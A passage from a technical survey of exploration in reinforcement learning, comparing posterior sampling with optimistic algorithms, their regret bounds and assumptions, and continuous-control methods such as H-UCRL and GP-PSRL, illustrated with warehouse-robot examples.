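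Across nine tasks, CoLaP succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 45% for the same world model with its original planner. It did poorly on two of the three tasks that involved moving objects. When the task was to push a block around a pit, CoLaP succeeded in 14% of episodes, while the original planner pushed the block straight across and succeeded in 38%. CoLaP looked only five steps ahead, which was rarely enough to complete the safe route.

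## What does posterior sampling guarantee, and for which environments?

An optimistic agent plans with the most favorable model that its data allow. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) instead plans with a model drawn at random from those that remain plausible. Its regret bounds are of the same order as those of the best optimistic algorithms, but they hold on average over the agent's prior distribution of environments, so the agent may do much worse in a particular environment.

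### One random model per episode

The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over MDPs reflecting what its designers consider likely. Before each episode, it updates the prior with its data to get the posterior, draws one MDP from the posterior and follows that MDP's optimal policy. Osband and colleagues trace the idea to a 1933 paper by Thompson, and its use in reinforcement learning to Strens in 2000. For problems with no changing state, researchers call it *Thompson sampling*.

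For transition probabilities in a table, the usual prior is a *Dirichlet distribution*, which the agent updates by counting. Suppose a shortcut has three possible destinations and the robot starts with a count of 1 for each. After ten trips, six ending at the depot, three in an aisle and one in the stairwell, the counts are 7, 4 and 2. The average draw gives the stairwell a probability of 2/13, or 15%, with a standard deviation across draws of about 10 percentage points. After 1,000 trips in the same proportions, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

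Drawing a model in this way means that the agent follows each policy with exactly the probability that the policy is optimal, given the data. Suppose the robot knows that trips along route A succeed half the time. Trips along B succeed 30% of the time, but the robot begins with a uniform prior for this number. If the observed share of successes is always 30%, it chooses B with these probabilities:

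| Trips along B so far | Successes | Chance that the next trip is along B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 11% |
| 20 | 6 | 3.9% |
| 30 | 9 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 15 | 0.2% |

The optimistic robot in the earlier example took B 47 times in a row and then stopped. The PSRL robot never rules out B completely. It mixes trips along B with trips along A, and takes B for the 50th time only after several thousand trips in total.

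### Why the optimal values cancel

The regret of an episode splits into the same two parts as before. Let Ṽ be the value that the sampled model predicts for the policy π. Since π is optimal for that model, Ṽ is also the model's optimal value. Then

V* − V^π = (V* − Ṽ) + (Ṽ − V^π).

Optimism makes the first part of the regret, V* − Ṽ, zero or negative in every episode, as long as the confidence set contains the true model. In PSRL, this part can be positive, but its expected value is zero if the environment is drawn from the prior. In that case, the true model and the sampled model have the same distribution given the data, so their optimal values have the same expectation. The expected regret therefore equals the expected value of Ṽ − V^π. By the value-difference identity, this is the expected sum of the sampled model's one-step errors along the path the agent takes.

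A small example shows how the cancellation works. Suppose A returns 0.5, and the posterior gives a 30% probability that B returns 0.8 and a 70% probability that it returns 0.3. The true model and the sampled model are independent draws from this posterior, so there are four cases:

| True return of B | Sampled return of B | Probability | Regret | Predicted minus true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
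| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 21% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 21% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.105 | 0.105 |

In the second case, the robot stays on A and misses a better route, although its prediction for A is correct. In the third, it takes B and gets 0.5 less than the model predicted. The second case has a loss but no visible prediction error, and the larger error in the third case offsets this when the cases are averaged.

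The cancellation depends on averaging over both possibilities for B. If B in fact returns 0.8, only the first two cases can occur. The expected regret is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while the expected prediction error is zero.

The rest of the proof follows the one for optimistic algorithms, which also uses confidence sets. A confidence set depends only on the data, so the sampled model is as likely as the true one to lie in it. When both are in the set, they can't be far apart. Here only the proof uses these sets, so a better analysis can improve the bound without changing the algorithm.

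Osband and Van Roy (2017) prove a general theorem in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* If an optimistic algorithm plans over a confidence set of MDPs and its regret proof has the standard two parts, then PSRL's regret, averaged over the prior, is at most about twice that algorithm's regret bound. This holds even if nobody has invented the optimistic algorithm yet or its planning problem is too hard to solve.

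### From the first bound to the best possible rate

*Bayesian regret* is regret averaged over the prior, and *frequentist regret* is regret in one fixed environment. The main Bayesian regret bounds for tabular PSRL are below, along with the factor multiplying √K for 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode. Both leave out constants and logarithms.

| Analysis | Prior | Transitions | Order of Bayesian regret | Factor | Best possible factor |
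|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | Any | Same at every step | S√(AH³K) | 17,889 | 400 |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | Independent Dirichlet | Same at every step | √(SAH³K) | 1,789 | 400 |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Any | May differ by step | √(SAH³K) | 1,789 | 1,789 |

The last two bounds have the same formula, but only the last matches the lower bound for its setting. When the transitions are the same at every step, the best possible rate is smaller by a factor of √H. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that PSRL reaches this smaller rate.

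Their independence assumption is restrictive. Under it, a robot that slips on one wet patch learns nothing about the others, even though the same cleaning machine may have wet them all. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, allow any dependence between states, actions, rewards and steps of the episode, without changing PSRL.

The one-step error is the difficult part. For the agent's current state and action, let P* be the true transition probabilities and P_k the sampled ones. Let V* and V_k be the optimal values of the next states in the true and sampled models. The error in the transitions is (P_k − P*)V_k, the difference between the expected values of V_k under P_k and P*.

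UCBVI's proof saved a factor of √S because V* is fixed. The same argument doesn't apply to V_k, which comes from the same draw as P_k and may be high at exactly the states whose probabilities the draw overestimates. A bound that covers every possible V_k brings the factor of √S back. Osband and Van Roy avoided this by comparing Dirichlet draws with draws from a normal distribution, but this comparison works only for their priors.

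Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies p̂ between the two models:

(P_k − P*)V_k = (P_k − p̂)V_k + (p̂ − P*)V* + (p̂ − P*)(V_k − V*).

The second term pairs the true model with its own values, which are fixed, so its bound needs no factor of √S. The first term pairs the sampled model with its own values, and the proof bounds it using a confidence set. This set contains every model M for which the observed average of M's values is close to the average M predicts, as it very probably would be if the data had come from M. The true model is very likely to be in the set, and so is the sampled model, again because the two have the same distribution given the data.

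Only the third term needs the bound with √S, and it contains the difference between the sampled and true values, which shrinks as the agent learns. Goo and Hong prove that the variance of this difference, added up over an episode, is at most 2H times the sum of the model's errors and the regret in that episode. A cruder argument would only bound the variance by order H² in every episode, however much the agent had learned, and would leave √S in the final rate.

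The total error x now satisfies x ≤ a + b√x, where a is of order √(SAH³K) and b² is of order S²AH². Since b√x is at most x/2 + b²/2, x is at most 2a + b². The extra factor of S therefore ends up in b², which hardly grows with K.

In the example with 100 states, b² is about 16 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This term is the larger part of the bound for the first 80 million episodes, and the full bound exceeds the maximum possible regret for about the first 880,000 episodes. The theorem also assumes that the agent draws exactly from the posterior and solves each sampled MDP exactly. Exact draws may be hard to compute when the prior is complicated.

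### Why UCRL2 explores more than it needs to

PSRL had much lower regret than UCRL2 in Osband and colleagues' simulations. One test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent gets a small reward for drifting to the left end and a much larger one for swimming against the current to the right end. With resets every 20 steps, PSRL's regret over 10,000 steps was 69 and UCRL2's was 1,260. Without resets, PSRL's was 106 and UCRL2's was 3,640. On random MDPs with ten states and five actions, UCRL2's regret was about 6 times PSRL's with resets and 15 times without.

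Osband and Van Roy attribute the difference to how UCRL2 combines its confidence intervals. UCRL2 gives every state and action its own interval, then plans as if all the errors were in the agent's favor. Suppose a route has 100 stretches, and the estimated return of each has an independent standard error of 0.01. The errors partly cancel, so the standard error for the whole route is 0.1. A planner that adds two standard errors to every stretch raises the route's estimate by 2, or 20 times the route's standard error. If the errors are normally distributed, the probability that all 100 stretches are at least two standard errors better than estimated is about 10⁻¹⁶⁴. In a sampled model, some stretches are better than estimated and others worse, so the total is typically off by about 0.1.

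The optimistic robot therefore keeps trying bad routes long after its combined data have ruled them out. The same thing happens when a planner adds a separate margin at each step of an episode. In Osband and Van Roy's tests, the optimistic estimates became far too high as the number of states grew, even when the algorithm was given all the transition probabilities and had to learn only the rewards.

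They also measured how long UCRL2 and PSRL took to learn on chains of N states, with N up to 100 and episodes of length N. Only a policy that always goes right earns anything on average in these chains. The learning time grew roughly like N⁵ for UCRL2 and N³ for PSRL, which matches the proven bound for UCRL2 and the conjectured rate for PSRL. PSRL found the optimal policy in every run.

Osband and Van Roy suspected that an optimistic algorithm as efficient as PSRL would need confidence sets too complicated to plan with. In linear bandits, finding the most optimistic action can indeed be NP-hard. UCBVI, which appeared in the same year, weakens the argument for tabular problems. It reaches the best worst-case rate with ordinary backups, although it still adds a separate bonus for each state and action. So the comparison with UCRL2 counts more against one way of building confidence sets than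 against optimism itself.

### From the average to one environment

A warehouse operator wants to know what will happen in their one warehouse. Goo and Hong's theorem holds for any prior, as long as the environment is drawn from the prior that the agent uses, so it doesn't cover an agent that uses the wrong prior.

Markov's inequality gives a partial answer. If a group of environments has prior probability p and the average regret over the whole prior is R, the average regret within the group is at most R/p. Regret is never negative, so a higher average within the group would push the overall average above R. For a group with prior probability 0.01, the expected regret can be up to 100 times the overall average. If the Bayesian bound is the earlier 50√K, which is informative after 2,500 episodes, the bound for this group becomes informative only after 25 million.

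Osband and colleagues use this argument to show that PSRL eventually learns in every group of MDPs with positive prior probability. Within such a group, regret divided by T^α tends to zero in probability for every α above 1/2. But a single MDP usually has zero prior probability, because transition probabilities vary continuously, and a group of similar MDPs can have an extremely small prior probability.

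Suppose an MDP has 20 states and 4 actions, and each of the 80 state-action pairs has two possible next states, with an independent uniform prior on their probabilities. The MDPs whose transition probabilities are all within 0.01 of given values between 0.01 and 0.99 have a total prior probability of 0.02⁸⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁶. Dividing the average regret by this number gives a bound too large to be useful.

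Conversely, a frequentist bound that holds for every environment in a class also holds on average under any prior over that class.

### When the prior is wrong

The chain experiments are encouraging because the chains were far from typical of the uniform priors that PSRL used. However, a confident prior that is wrong does more damage than a uniform prior, which rules nothing out.

Suppose again that trips along A succeed half the time, and that B succeeds either 70% or 30% of the time. The 70% model is true, but the designers consider B risky and give that model a prior probability of 0.001. Trips along A don't change this probability, because A has the same success rate under both models. The robot therefore has a 0.001 chance of drawing the true model on each trip until it first tries B, which takes 1,000 trips on average. Each trip along A adds 0.2 to the regret, so the regret by then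 averages about 200.

If the first trip along B succeeds, the average wait until the next trip along B falls to about 430 trips. If it fails, the wait rises to about 2,330. Success has probability 0.7 and failure 0.3, so the expected wait is still 1,000 trips.

Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, prove that in general the expected value of 1/p_t never changes, where p_t is the posterior probability of the true model at step t. In most runs, the robot eventually becomes confident that B is better and takes it almost every time. The average wait stays at 1,000 because the wait becomes extremely long in a few unlucky runs.

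For two actions and two models, Liu and Li determine how the worst-case regret depends on the prior probability p of the true model. It is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. These are the values for 10,000 steps, leaving out constants:

| Prior probability of the true model | Order of worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 141 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 |

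A good prior thus greatly reduces regret, and a bad one increases it just as much. The upper bound on worst-case regret grows more slowly than the 1/p from Markov's inequality, since making the prior probability p 100 times smaller makes the bound only 10 times larger. This bound covers only two models and assumes that no single observation can change the odds between them by too much. With uncountably many models and no assumption that similar models predict similar rewards, worst-case regret can grow in proportion to T.

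The same mechanism makes posterior sampling efficient when the prior is right. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, point out that posterior sampling tries an action less than once on average in T steps if the action's prior probability of being the best is below 1/T. A news site choosing among many new articles can therefore skip nearly all the unpromising ones.

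If the prior is wrong, the agent may skip the best action in the same way. Suppose the robot's prior gives the good model for B a probability of one in a million. In 10,000 trips, the robot has only a 1% chance of trying B, and its expected loss is at least 1,980 out of a possible 2,000. An optimistic robot whose confidence set does not depend on the prior would try B on its first trip.

Designers may also use a slightly wrong prior for many short tasks, such as recommending articles to one new reader after another. In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) measure the error by the *total variation distance* between the agent's prior and the true distribution of tasks, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is ε, each task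 lasts n rounds and average rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Thompson sampling with the wrong prior loses at most 2n²ε per task compared with using the right prior.

One factor of n comes from the number of rounds. In each round, the wrong prior changes the action with average probability at most 2ε, so the probability of any change during the task is at most 2nε. The other factor comes from the size of the loss, because a single changed action can lead to different data and affect all n rounds.

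With ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 for a task of 10 rounds, where the maximum loss is 10. At 50 rounds, the bound equals the maximum loss, so it is uninformative from then on. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss over n rounds is about n²ε/2, so the bound can't be much better in general. The bound extends to decision problems with changing states, but it doesn't help an operator with one fixed environment, because a distribution that always produces the same environment has a distance of 1 − p from a prior that gives this environment probability p. For small p, this distance is close to the maximum of 1.

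Cai and colleagues get a bound without the factor of n² by measuring a model's error as its loss when predicting the next outcome in recorded data. This loss rises sharply when the model gives a very low probability to something that happens. For a given prediction loss, their bound on total regret grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. This bound is also an average over tasks.

### Adding optimism to posterior sampling

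Researchers have also modified posterior sampling to give it a guarantee in every environment. They need a substitute for the cancellation of optimal values, because single draws can repeatedly underestimate the best policy's value in a fixed environment.

The algorithm in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022) draws on the order of S transition distributions from a deliberately widened posterior for each action the agent has tried often enough in a given state. The planner treats each draw as a separate action and can choose the most favorable. If each draw had a 10% chance of being at least as favorable as the truth, the chance that 100 independent draws all fell short would be about 0.003%. The optimistic part of the usual proof then works again, without a correct prior.

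Agrawal and Jia's 2022 regret bound is of order DS√(AT), the same as UCRL2's, and holds with high probability in any MDP with a finite diameter D. Their earlier version, *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017), stated a tighter bound of order D√(SAT) for long enough runs, but *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) reported a significant error in the analysis. The 2022 bound is larger by a factor of √S, which is 10 for an MDP with 100 states. Agrawal and Jia write that it isn't clear whether the algorithm needs the extra samples or whether the larger bound is only a result of how they proved it.

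The algorithm starts from a uniform prior, regardless of what the designers believe. It therefore can't rule out a good route just because someone considered it risky, but it also can't use what the designers know about the building.

Two later algorithms, OPSRL and Bayes-UCBVI, reach the best worst-case order of regret over K episodes, √(H³SAK), when transitions may differ by step. OPSRL also picks the most favorable of several draws, but the number of draws per state and action grows only logarithmically with S, A, H and K. Bayes-UCBVI scores each action by a high quantile of its posterior value instead of drawing at random. It thus uses the posterior to set the margin that UCBVI gets from a formula. In the first example, a robot that used the 99% quantile would still take B after 20 trips with 6 successes, because the probability that B is better than A is 3.9%. It would stop between the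 30th and the 40th trip, when this probability falls below 1%.

Goo and Hong note that these guarantees do not apply to plain PSRL, which uses a single unmodified draw. Osband and Van Roy thought a suitably uninformative prior might allow a worst-case bound for plain PSRL, since PSRL had solved every chain they tried.

Model-free methods also show this difference between experiments and proofs. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) proves its regret bound for a version of its algorithm that computes learning targets slightly differently from the plain version it tests. The plain version did better than optimistic Q-learning in preliminary experiments.

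## What must a learned model satisfy for optimism to work in continuous control?

The tabular bounds rely on repeated visits to the same states. A robot whose state includes its exact position, heading and speed practically never returns to the same state, so it has to predict outcomes from similar states it has visited. Optimism then works only if the model's error bars are wide enough everywhere and also shrink quickly as data arrive. Curi and colleagues formalize both conditions in a theorem about H-UCRL, their algorithm for continuous control.

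### Hallucinated control

Suppose the next state is f(s,a) plus noise, where f is the unknown dynamics. For each coordinate of the next state, the agent learns a prediction μ(s,a) and an epistemic uncertainty σ(s,a), which give error bars μ ± βσ for some multiplier β. To copy UCRL2 directly, the agent would have to search over all policies and over all dynamics functions that stay within the error bars at every state and action, which is intractable in general.

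H-UCRL writes each of these functions as

f̃(s,a) = μ(s,a) + β·σ(s,a)·η(s,a),

where η lies between −1 and 1 in every coordinate. At η = 1 the next state is at the top of the error bar, and at η = −1 it is at the bottom. The planner treats η as a second set of controls that cost nothing to use. Curi and colleagues call these controls *hallucinated*, because the agent has them only in its model.

Suppose a robot earns a reward only if it reaches a depot 12 meters away within 10 steps, and driving uses up battery. The model predicts that the robot moves 1 meter per step at full speed, with an error bar of ±0.25 meters. A greedy robot plans with the prediction alone, which takes it only 10 meters, so it stays where it is. An optimistic plan with η = 1 at every step uses the top of the error bar and reaches 12.5 meters, so the robot tries the trip. It covers 11 meters. If the new data change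 the estimate to 1.1 ± 0.05 meters per step, even the optimistic plan reaches only 11.5 meters, and the robot stops trying to reach the depot.

Any planner that works for a known model can look for the optimistic policy in this way, but at each step it must choose one extra number per state coordinate. For a robot arm with 14 state coordinates and 7 motors, it chooses 21 numbers per step, of which the arm carries out only the 7 motor commands. The error bars need to be right only for one-step predictions, because the planner builds the optimistic path step by step.

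### The assumptions

The theorem for H-UCRL assumes that the dynamics are *Lipschitz*, which means that moving the inputs by a distance x changes the output by at most L_f·x, for some constant L_f. The policies, the rewards, the predictions μ and the error bars σ must also be Lipschitz, with constants L_π, L_r, L_μ and L_σ. The dynamics of a robot at the top of a staircase can violate the first condition, since moving the robot a millimeter may make it fall instead of staying on the landing.

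The noise must be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large disturbances are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution. The analysis also assumes that the reward function is known, that the system resets to a known state for each episode, and that the dynamics never change.

The most demanding assumption is that the model is *calibrated*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(s,a) − μ(s,a)| ≤ β·σ(s,a)

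must hold in every coordinate, at every state and action, and after every episode, all at once.

A model can have a low average error on test data without being calibrated. Suppose its error bars contain the true dynamics at 95% of the states and actions in a test set. Over 1,000 episodes of 20 steps, the bars would miss the true dynamics about 1,000 times, even if the agent visited only states like those in the test set. The calibration assumption allows no misses, including at states the agent has never visited, where a single miss can permanently rule out the best policy.

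The proof compares the real path with the optimistic path that the agent imagines, so f must also lie within the error bars along the optimistic path. The real robot may never visit those states, so a test set of real transitions can't confirm that this condition holds.

### When Gaussian processes are calibrated

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that treats the values of an unknown function at any set of points as jointly normal. A *kernel* k(x,x′) specifies how strongly the values at two points are correlated. With the popular squared exponential kernel, the correlation falls smoothly with distance. Suppose this kernel has a length scale of 1 meter and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A single measurement then reduces the uncertainty from 1 to 0.10 at the measured spot, 0.48 half a meter away, 0.80 one meter away and 0.99 two meters away.

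For a fixed kernel, the model's error bars depend only on where the agent measured, not on what it observed. If the real dynamics change much more abruptly than the kernel allows, surprising measurements will move the predictions but won't widen the error bars.

The guarantee therefore needs a condition on the function itself. Each kernel has an associated space of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), and the *RKHS norm* measures how large and irregular a function is relative to the kernel. If f has a norm of at most B and the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale σ₀, the error bars are calibrated with

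β = B + 4σ₀·√(I + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where I is the amount of information the data contain about f. For B = 2, σ₀ = 0.1, I = 50 and δ = 0.05, β is 4.9. If the true norm is 10, the formula requires 12.9, so bars based on B = 2 are less than half as wide as the guarantee needs. The designers have to know B in advance, because finitely many measurements can't rule out a narrow bump between the measured points.

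Neural networks have no comparable result. Curi and colleagues write that these networks aren't calibrated in general but can be recalibrated to meet the assumption. Recalibration typically uses held-out data to adjust the width of the error bars. This can make the error bars right on average for similar data, but it doesn't show that they are right in states where nobody has collected data.

### Information gain

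The model's error bars must narrow as the agent collects data, because error bars wide enough to cover every possible outcome are calibrated but teach the agent nothing. Curi and colleagues measure the speed of learning with I_K, the sum of the model's squared uncertainty σ² over all the steps of K episodes, for whichever states and actions make this sum largest. If the model doesn't generalize at all, I_K grows in proportion to the number of steps and the regret bound is useless.

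For Gaussian processes, I_K is bounded in terms of the *information gain* γ_n, the most that n noisy measurements can reveal about the function. If M is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the measured points, the information in the measurements is

½·ln det(identity + M/σ₀²),

and γ_n is the largest value this can take for any n points. With σ₀ = 0.1, one measurement yields 2.3 units of information. A hundred measurements at the same spot yield only 4.6, because each one mostly repeats the last, but a hundred at unrelated spots yield 231. A smooth kernel leaves few unrelated spots in a bounded space, so γ_n grows slowly. It grows like a power of ln n for the squared exponential kernel. For the rougher Matérn kernels, the best known bounds grow like a power of n itself.

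I_K is at most of order H·d·γ, where d is the number of state coordinates and γ is the information gain after KHd measurements, one per coordinate at each step. The factor of H appears because the agent updates its model only between episodes, so it might visit the same uncertain spot H times before the error bar there shrinks.

### The regret bound and its exponential factor

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, H-UCRL's regret over K episodes is at most of order

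(L_σ·β)^H · √(K·H³·I_K).

The first factor is exponential in the episode length H. If L_σβ = 2 and H = 20, it is 2²⁰, or about a million. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and I_K = 100, the bound without its constants exceeds the maximum possible regret for about the first 2.2 × 10¹⁵ episodes. Without the exponential factor, it would exceed that maximum for only the first 2,000 episodes.

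The factor comes from the distance between the real path and the optimistic one. Let g be this distance at some step, with the same noise on both paths. The dynamics can enlarge the distance to L_f·g. The imagined robot may also be in a place with wider error bars than the real one, by up to L_σ·g, and wider bars let it hallucinate larger moves. For a policy whose actions don't depend on the state, the next distance is therefore at most

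2βσ + (L_f + 2βL_σ)·g,

where σ is the uncertainty at the real state. The second term compounds at every step.

The short form (L_σβ)^H also understates the problem. The proof adds 1 to the multiplier to keep it above 1, so the multiplier is 6 when L_f = 1 and L_σβ = 2. With H = 20, raising it to the power H − 1 gives about 6 × 10¹⁴, while the short form gives about a million.

For Gaussian processes, β grows with the information gain, so the exponential factor grows during the run. With a squared exponential kernel, the bound contains ln K raised to the power (H + 1)/2, which is 10.5 for 20-step episodes. The regret bound is still sublinear, but (ln K)^10.5 is larger than √K until K reaches about 4 × 10⁴¹. With Matérn kernels, the bound isn't sublinear for long episodes, though Curi and colleagues expect it to be loose there.

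### Avoiding the exponential factor

The analysis of an earlier algorithm, GP-UCRL, avoids tracking how far the two paths diverge. *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2018) assumes a known constant L such that moving the average next state by a distance x changes the optimal future return by at most L·x. A one-step model error therefore changes that return by at most L times the error's size, whatever happens afterwards. The agent considers only models that satisfy this limit, and its regret is of order Lγ√T for a fixed environment, ignoring logarithms and some dependence on H. Unlike H-UCRL's analysis, the theorem also covers unknown rewards.

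L hides part of the difficulty because it can grow exponentially with H. Curi and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, L is at least of order H. If the dynamics can double a small difference in position at every step, L can be as large as about 2^H. When Curi and colleagues make a similar assumption in their proof, the factor (L_σβ)^H becomes L_f^H, which is 1 for L_f = 1 but about a million for L_f = 2 and H = 20. GP-UCRL also needs a bounded state space and a planner that can search over the restricted set of models, and no practical planner of this kind exists for continuous problems in general. A follow-up, *On Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2019), obtains the same guarantees with approximate kernels.

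*Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) removes the exponential factor by using the noise. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that f(s,a) = Wφ(s,a), with known features φ and an unknown matrix W. Its algorithm, LC³, fits W by least squares, builds a confidence set around the estimate and plans optimistically within that set.

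Suppose the noise in the robot's position has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters and the model's prediction of the average next position is off by 1 centimeter. The true and predicted distributions of the next position then overlap almost completely, and the probability of any event differs between them by at most 4 percentage points. If the remaining return lies between 0 and 20, the error changes its expected value by at most 0.8. This holds even if a difference of one centimeter determines whether the robot falls, so the dynamics don't have to be smooth. Less noise would reduce the overlap, but it would also make the estimate of W proportionally more accurate, so LC³'s bound depends on the noise level only through a logarithm.

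If costs are between 0 and 1 per step and m + d is at least H, the expected regret of LC³ over K episodes of H steps is at most of order √(m(m + d)H³K), where m is the number of features and d is the number of state coordinates. With 50 features, 14 coordinates and 20 steps, this bound falls below the maximum possible regret, HK, after about 64,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems* (2023) adapts the proof to bound the regret with high probability when total costs are bounded.

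Optimistic planning over the confidence set is NP-hard in general, and Kakade and colleagues assume an oracle that does it. Curi and colleagues report that Kakade and colleagues' experiments used posterior sampling instead.

| Algorithm | Order of regret after T steps | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| GP-UCRL | Lγ√T | Known limit L on how sharply values change, intractable planning |
| LC³ | Hγ√T | Known features, Gaussian noise, intractable planning |
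| H-UCRL | H^(3/2)·γ^((H+1)/2)·√T | Smooth dynamics and policies, exponential factor |

### How H-UCRL performed

Curi and colleagues tested H-UCRL with ensembles of five neural networks, using the ensemble's mean as the prediction and its spread as the error bar. They compared it with greedy planning and with approximate posterior sampling, which picked one of the five networks for each episode. The reward in each task was a score for the state minus ρ times a penalty for the action, and they ran each method five times for each of several values of ρ.

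In the pendulum task, the agent earned a reward only near the upright position, so the first small swings earned only a penalty. Without the penalty, all three methods learned the swing-up because random movements were enough to discover it. With a penalty of ρ = 0.1, greedy planning succeeded only some of the time, and at ρ = 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded. In the first episode, the pendulum reached the top in H-UCRL's simulated trajectory, and over the next few episodes the real trajectory came to match the simulated one.

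Optimism made no difference on two tasks with the seven-jointed arm of a simulated PR2 robot, reaching a randomly placed goal and pushing an object to a goal. After 50 episodes, all three methods did equally well at every penalty. The reward in these tasks rises steadily as the arm gets closer to the goal, so even a poor attempt shows which direction is better. When Curi and colleagues changed the reaching task to give a reward only near the goal, H-UCRL did better than the other two methods, especially at high penalties.

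H-UCRL also learned faster on Half-Cheetah, where a two-legged simulated robot has to run as fast as possible. It had an advantage even without a penalty, and a considerable one at ρ = 1. But on the pendulum without a penalty, it did worse than both other methods when the Gaussian process was approximated to reduce computation. Curi and colleagues suspect that the approximation underestimated the uncertainty.

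They also investigated why posterior sampling did badly. After the first episode, the optimistic planner always found a predicted swing-up, but planning with any one of the same five networks found none. The optimistic planner can follow one network's favorable prediction at one step and another's at the next. Posterior sampling uses one model for the whole path, so to offer the same variety over 20 steps it would need a separate model for each of the 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) sequences of networks. Increasing the ensemble to as many as 100 networks helped in only one run out of five at ρ = 0.1, and not at all at ρ = 0.2.

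The regret theorem doesn't explain these successes. It doesn't cover neural networks that may be miscalibrated, and the exponential factor in its bound would be about 10³⁰¹ for a 1,000-step Half-Cheetah episode with L_σβ = 2.

### Posterior sampling with Gaussian processes

If the agent can sample from an exact Gaussian process posterior, posterior sampling has a much smaller regret bound. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, analyze GP-PSRL, which is PSRL with a Gaussian process prior over the dynamics. Up to logarithms and a factor for the number of dimensions, its Bayesian regret is of order

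H·√(γ_T·T).

The result fixes three problems in earlier work. The first is that Gaussian noise can in principle push a robot arbitrarily far, and over an unbounded space the maximum information gain grows in proportion to T, which makes the bounds useless. Many earlier proofs assumed a bounded space. Curi and colleagues addressed the problem but could only show that the states stay within a distance that grows exponentially with episode length.

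Flynn and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, every state in the run stays within a distance of order √(D ln T), where D is the total number of state and action coordinates. The proof proceeds one step of the episode at a time. If the current state is within some radius, the largest value of a random function over that region is very unlikely to be much above its average. That average grows extremely slowly with the radius, so the next state is very probably not much farther out. Lengthening the run from 10,000 to 100 million steps makes the radius only about a third larger.

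The second defect was the growth rate. Most earlier proofs compared PSRL with an optimistic algorithm, which gave regret of order γ√T or worse. For Matérn kernels with a total of four state and action coordinates, the difference is large. A higher Matérn parameter means a smoother function:

| Kernel | Bound on information gain | Older rate, γ√T | New rate, √(γT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn 1/2 | T^0.80 | T^1.30 | T^0.90 |
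| Matérn 3/2 | T^0.57 | T^1.07 | T^0.79 |
| Matérn 5/2 | T^0.44 | T^0.94 | T^0.72 |

Since regret can't grow faster than T, the older rate guarantees nothing for the first two kernels.

The third defect concerned the priors. Proofs based on confidence sets required every function in the prior to have a bounded RKHS norm, which excludes Gaussian process priors. Chowdhury and Gopalan had a separate bound for Gaussian process priors, but it contained a factor exponential in the information gain and required a four-times-differentiable kernel. A 2021 proof by Fan and Ming treated the dynamics at the visited states as normally distributed, although the states the agent visits depend on the dynamics. The new theorem requires only a bounded kernel that meets a weak continuity condition, which the squared exponential and Matérn kernels satisfy.

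Flynn and colleagues ran GP-PSRL on a simulated navigation task with two state and two action coordinates, for 100 episodes of 20 steps with four different priors. Smoother priors led to lower regret. Regret grew at close to the predicted rates and roughly in proportion to H.

The boundedness condition excludes the linear kernel and therefore the standard model of linear systems, in which a bad policy can push the state farther out at every step. Flynn and colleagues expect that the agent would have to restrict itself to policies that keep such a system stable. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the reward function and the noise level, uses the right prior and finds an optimal policy for every function it draws.

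It is unknown whether GP-PSRL has a similar bound in one fixed environment, where the optimal values of the true and sampled models no longer cancel on average. Flynn and colleagues suggest sampling from a posterior tilted toward favorable models. However, that posterior is not a Gaussian process, so their bounds on the model's errors would need a new proof.

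## Which classes of models can optimism learn efficiently?

Besides Gaussian processes, engineers use other models that generalize from visited states to new ones, including physical formulas with unknown constants, mixtures of known models, and neural networks. Optimistic algorithms learn some of these classes quickly, but for neural networks the number of trials they need can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

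### What realizability guarantees

Suppose a robot can stand in 100 places in a warehouse, and each of 50 shelves can be full or empty. There are then 100 × 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁷. With 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, the best possible tabular regret rate, √(HSAT), exceeds T for about the first 9 × 10¹⁸ steps. Its designers therefore have to restrict the agent to a smaller class of models, such as those in which the contents of a shelf don't affect how the robot moves.

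Most of the theory assumes *realizability*, meaning that the true environment belongs to the model class. Suppose the class contains N models and the environment is deterministic. The agent deletes every model that contradicts its data, so it never deletes the true one. By the usual optimism argument, any suboptimal episode returns less than the chosen model predicted, so the agent deletes that model. Therefore, at most N − 1 episodes can be suboptimal.

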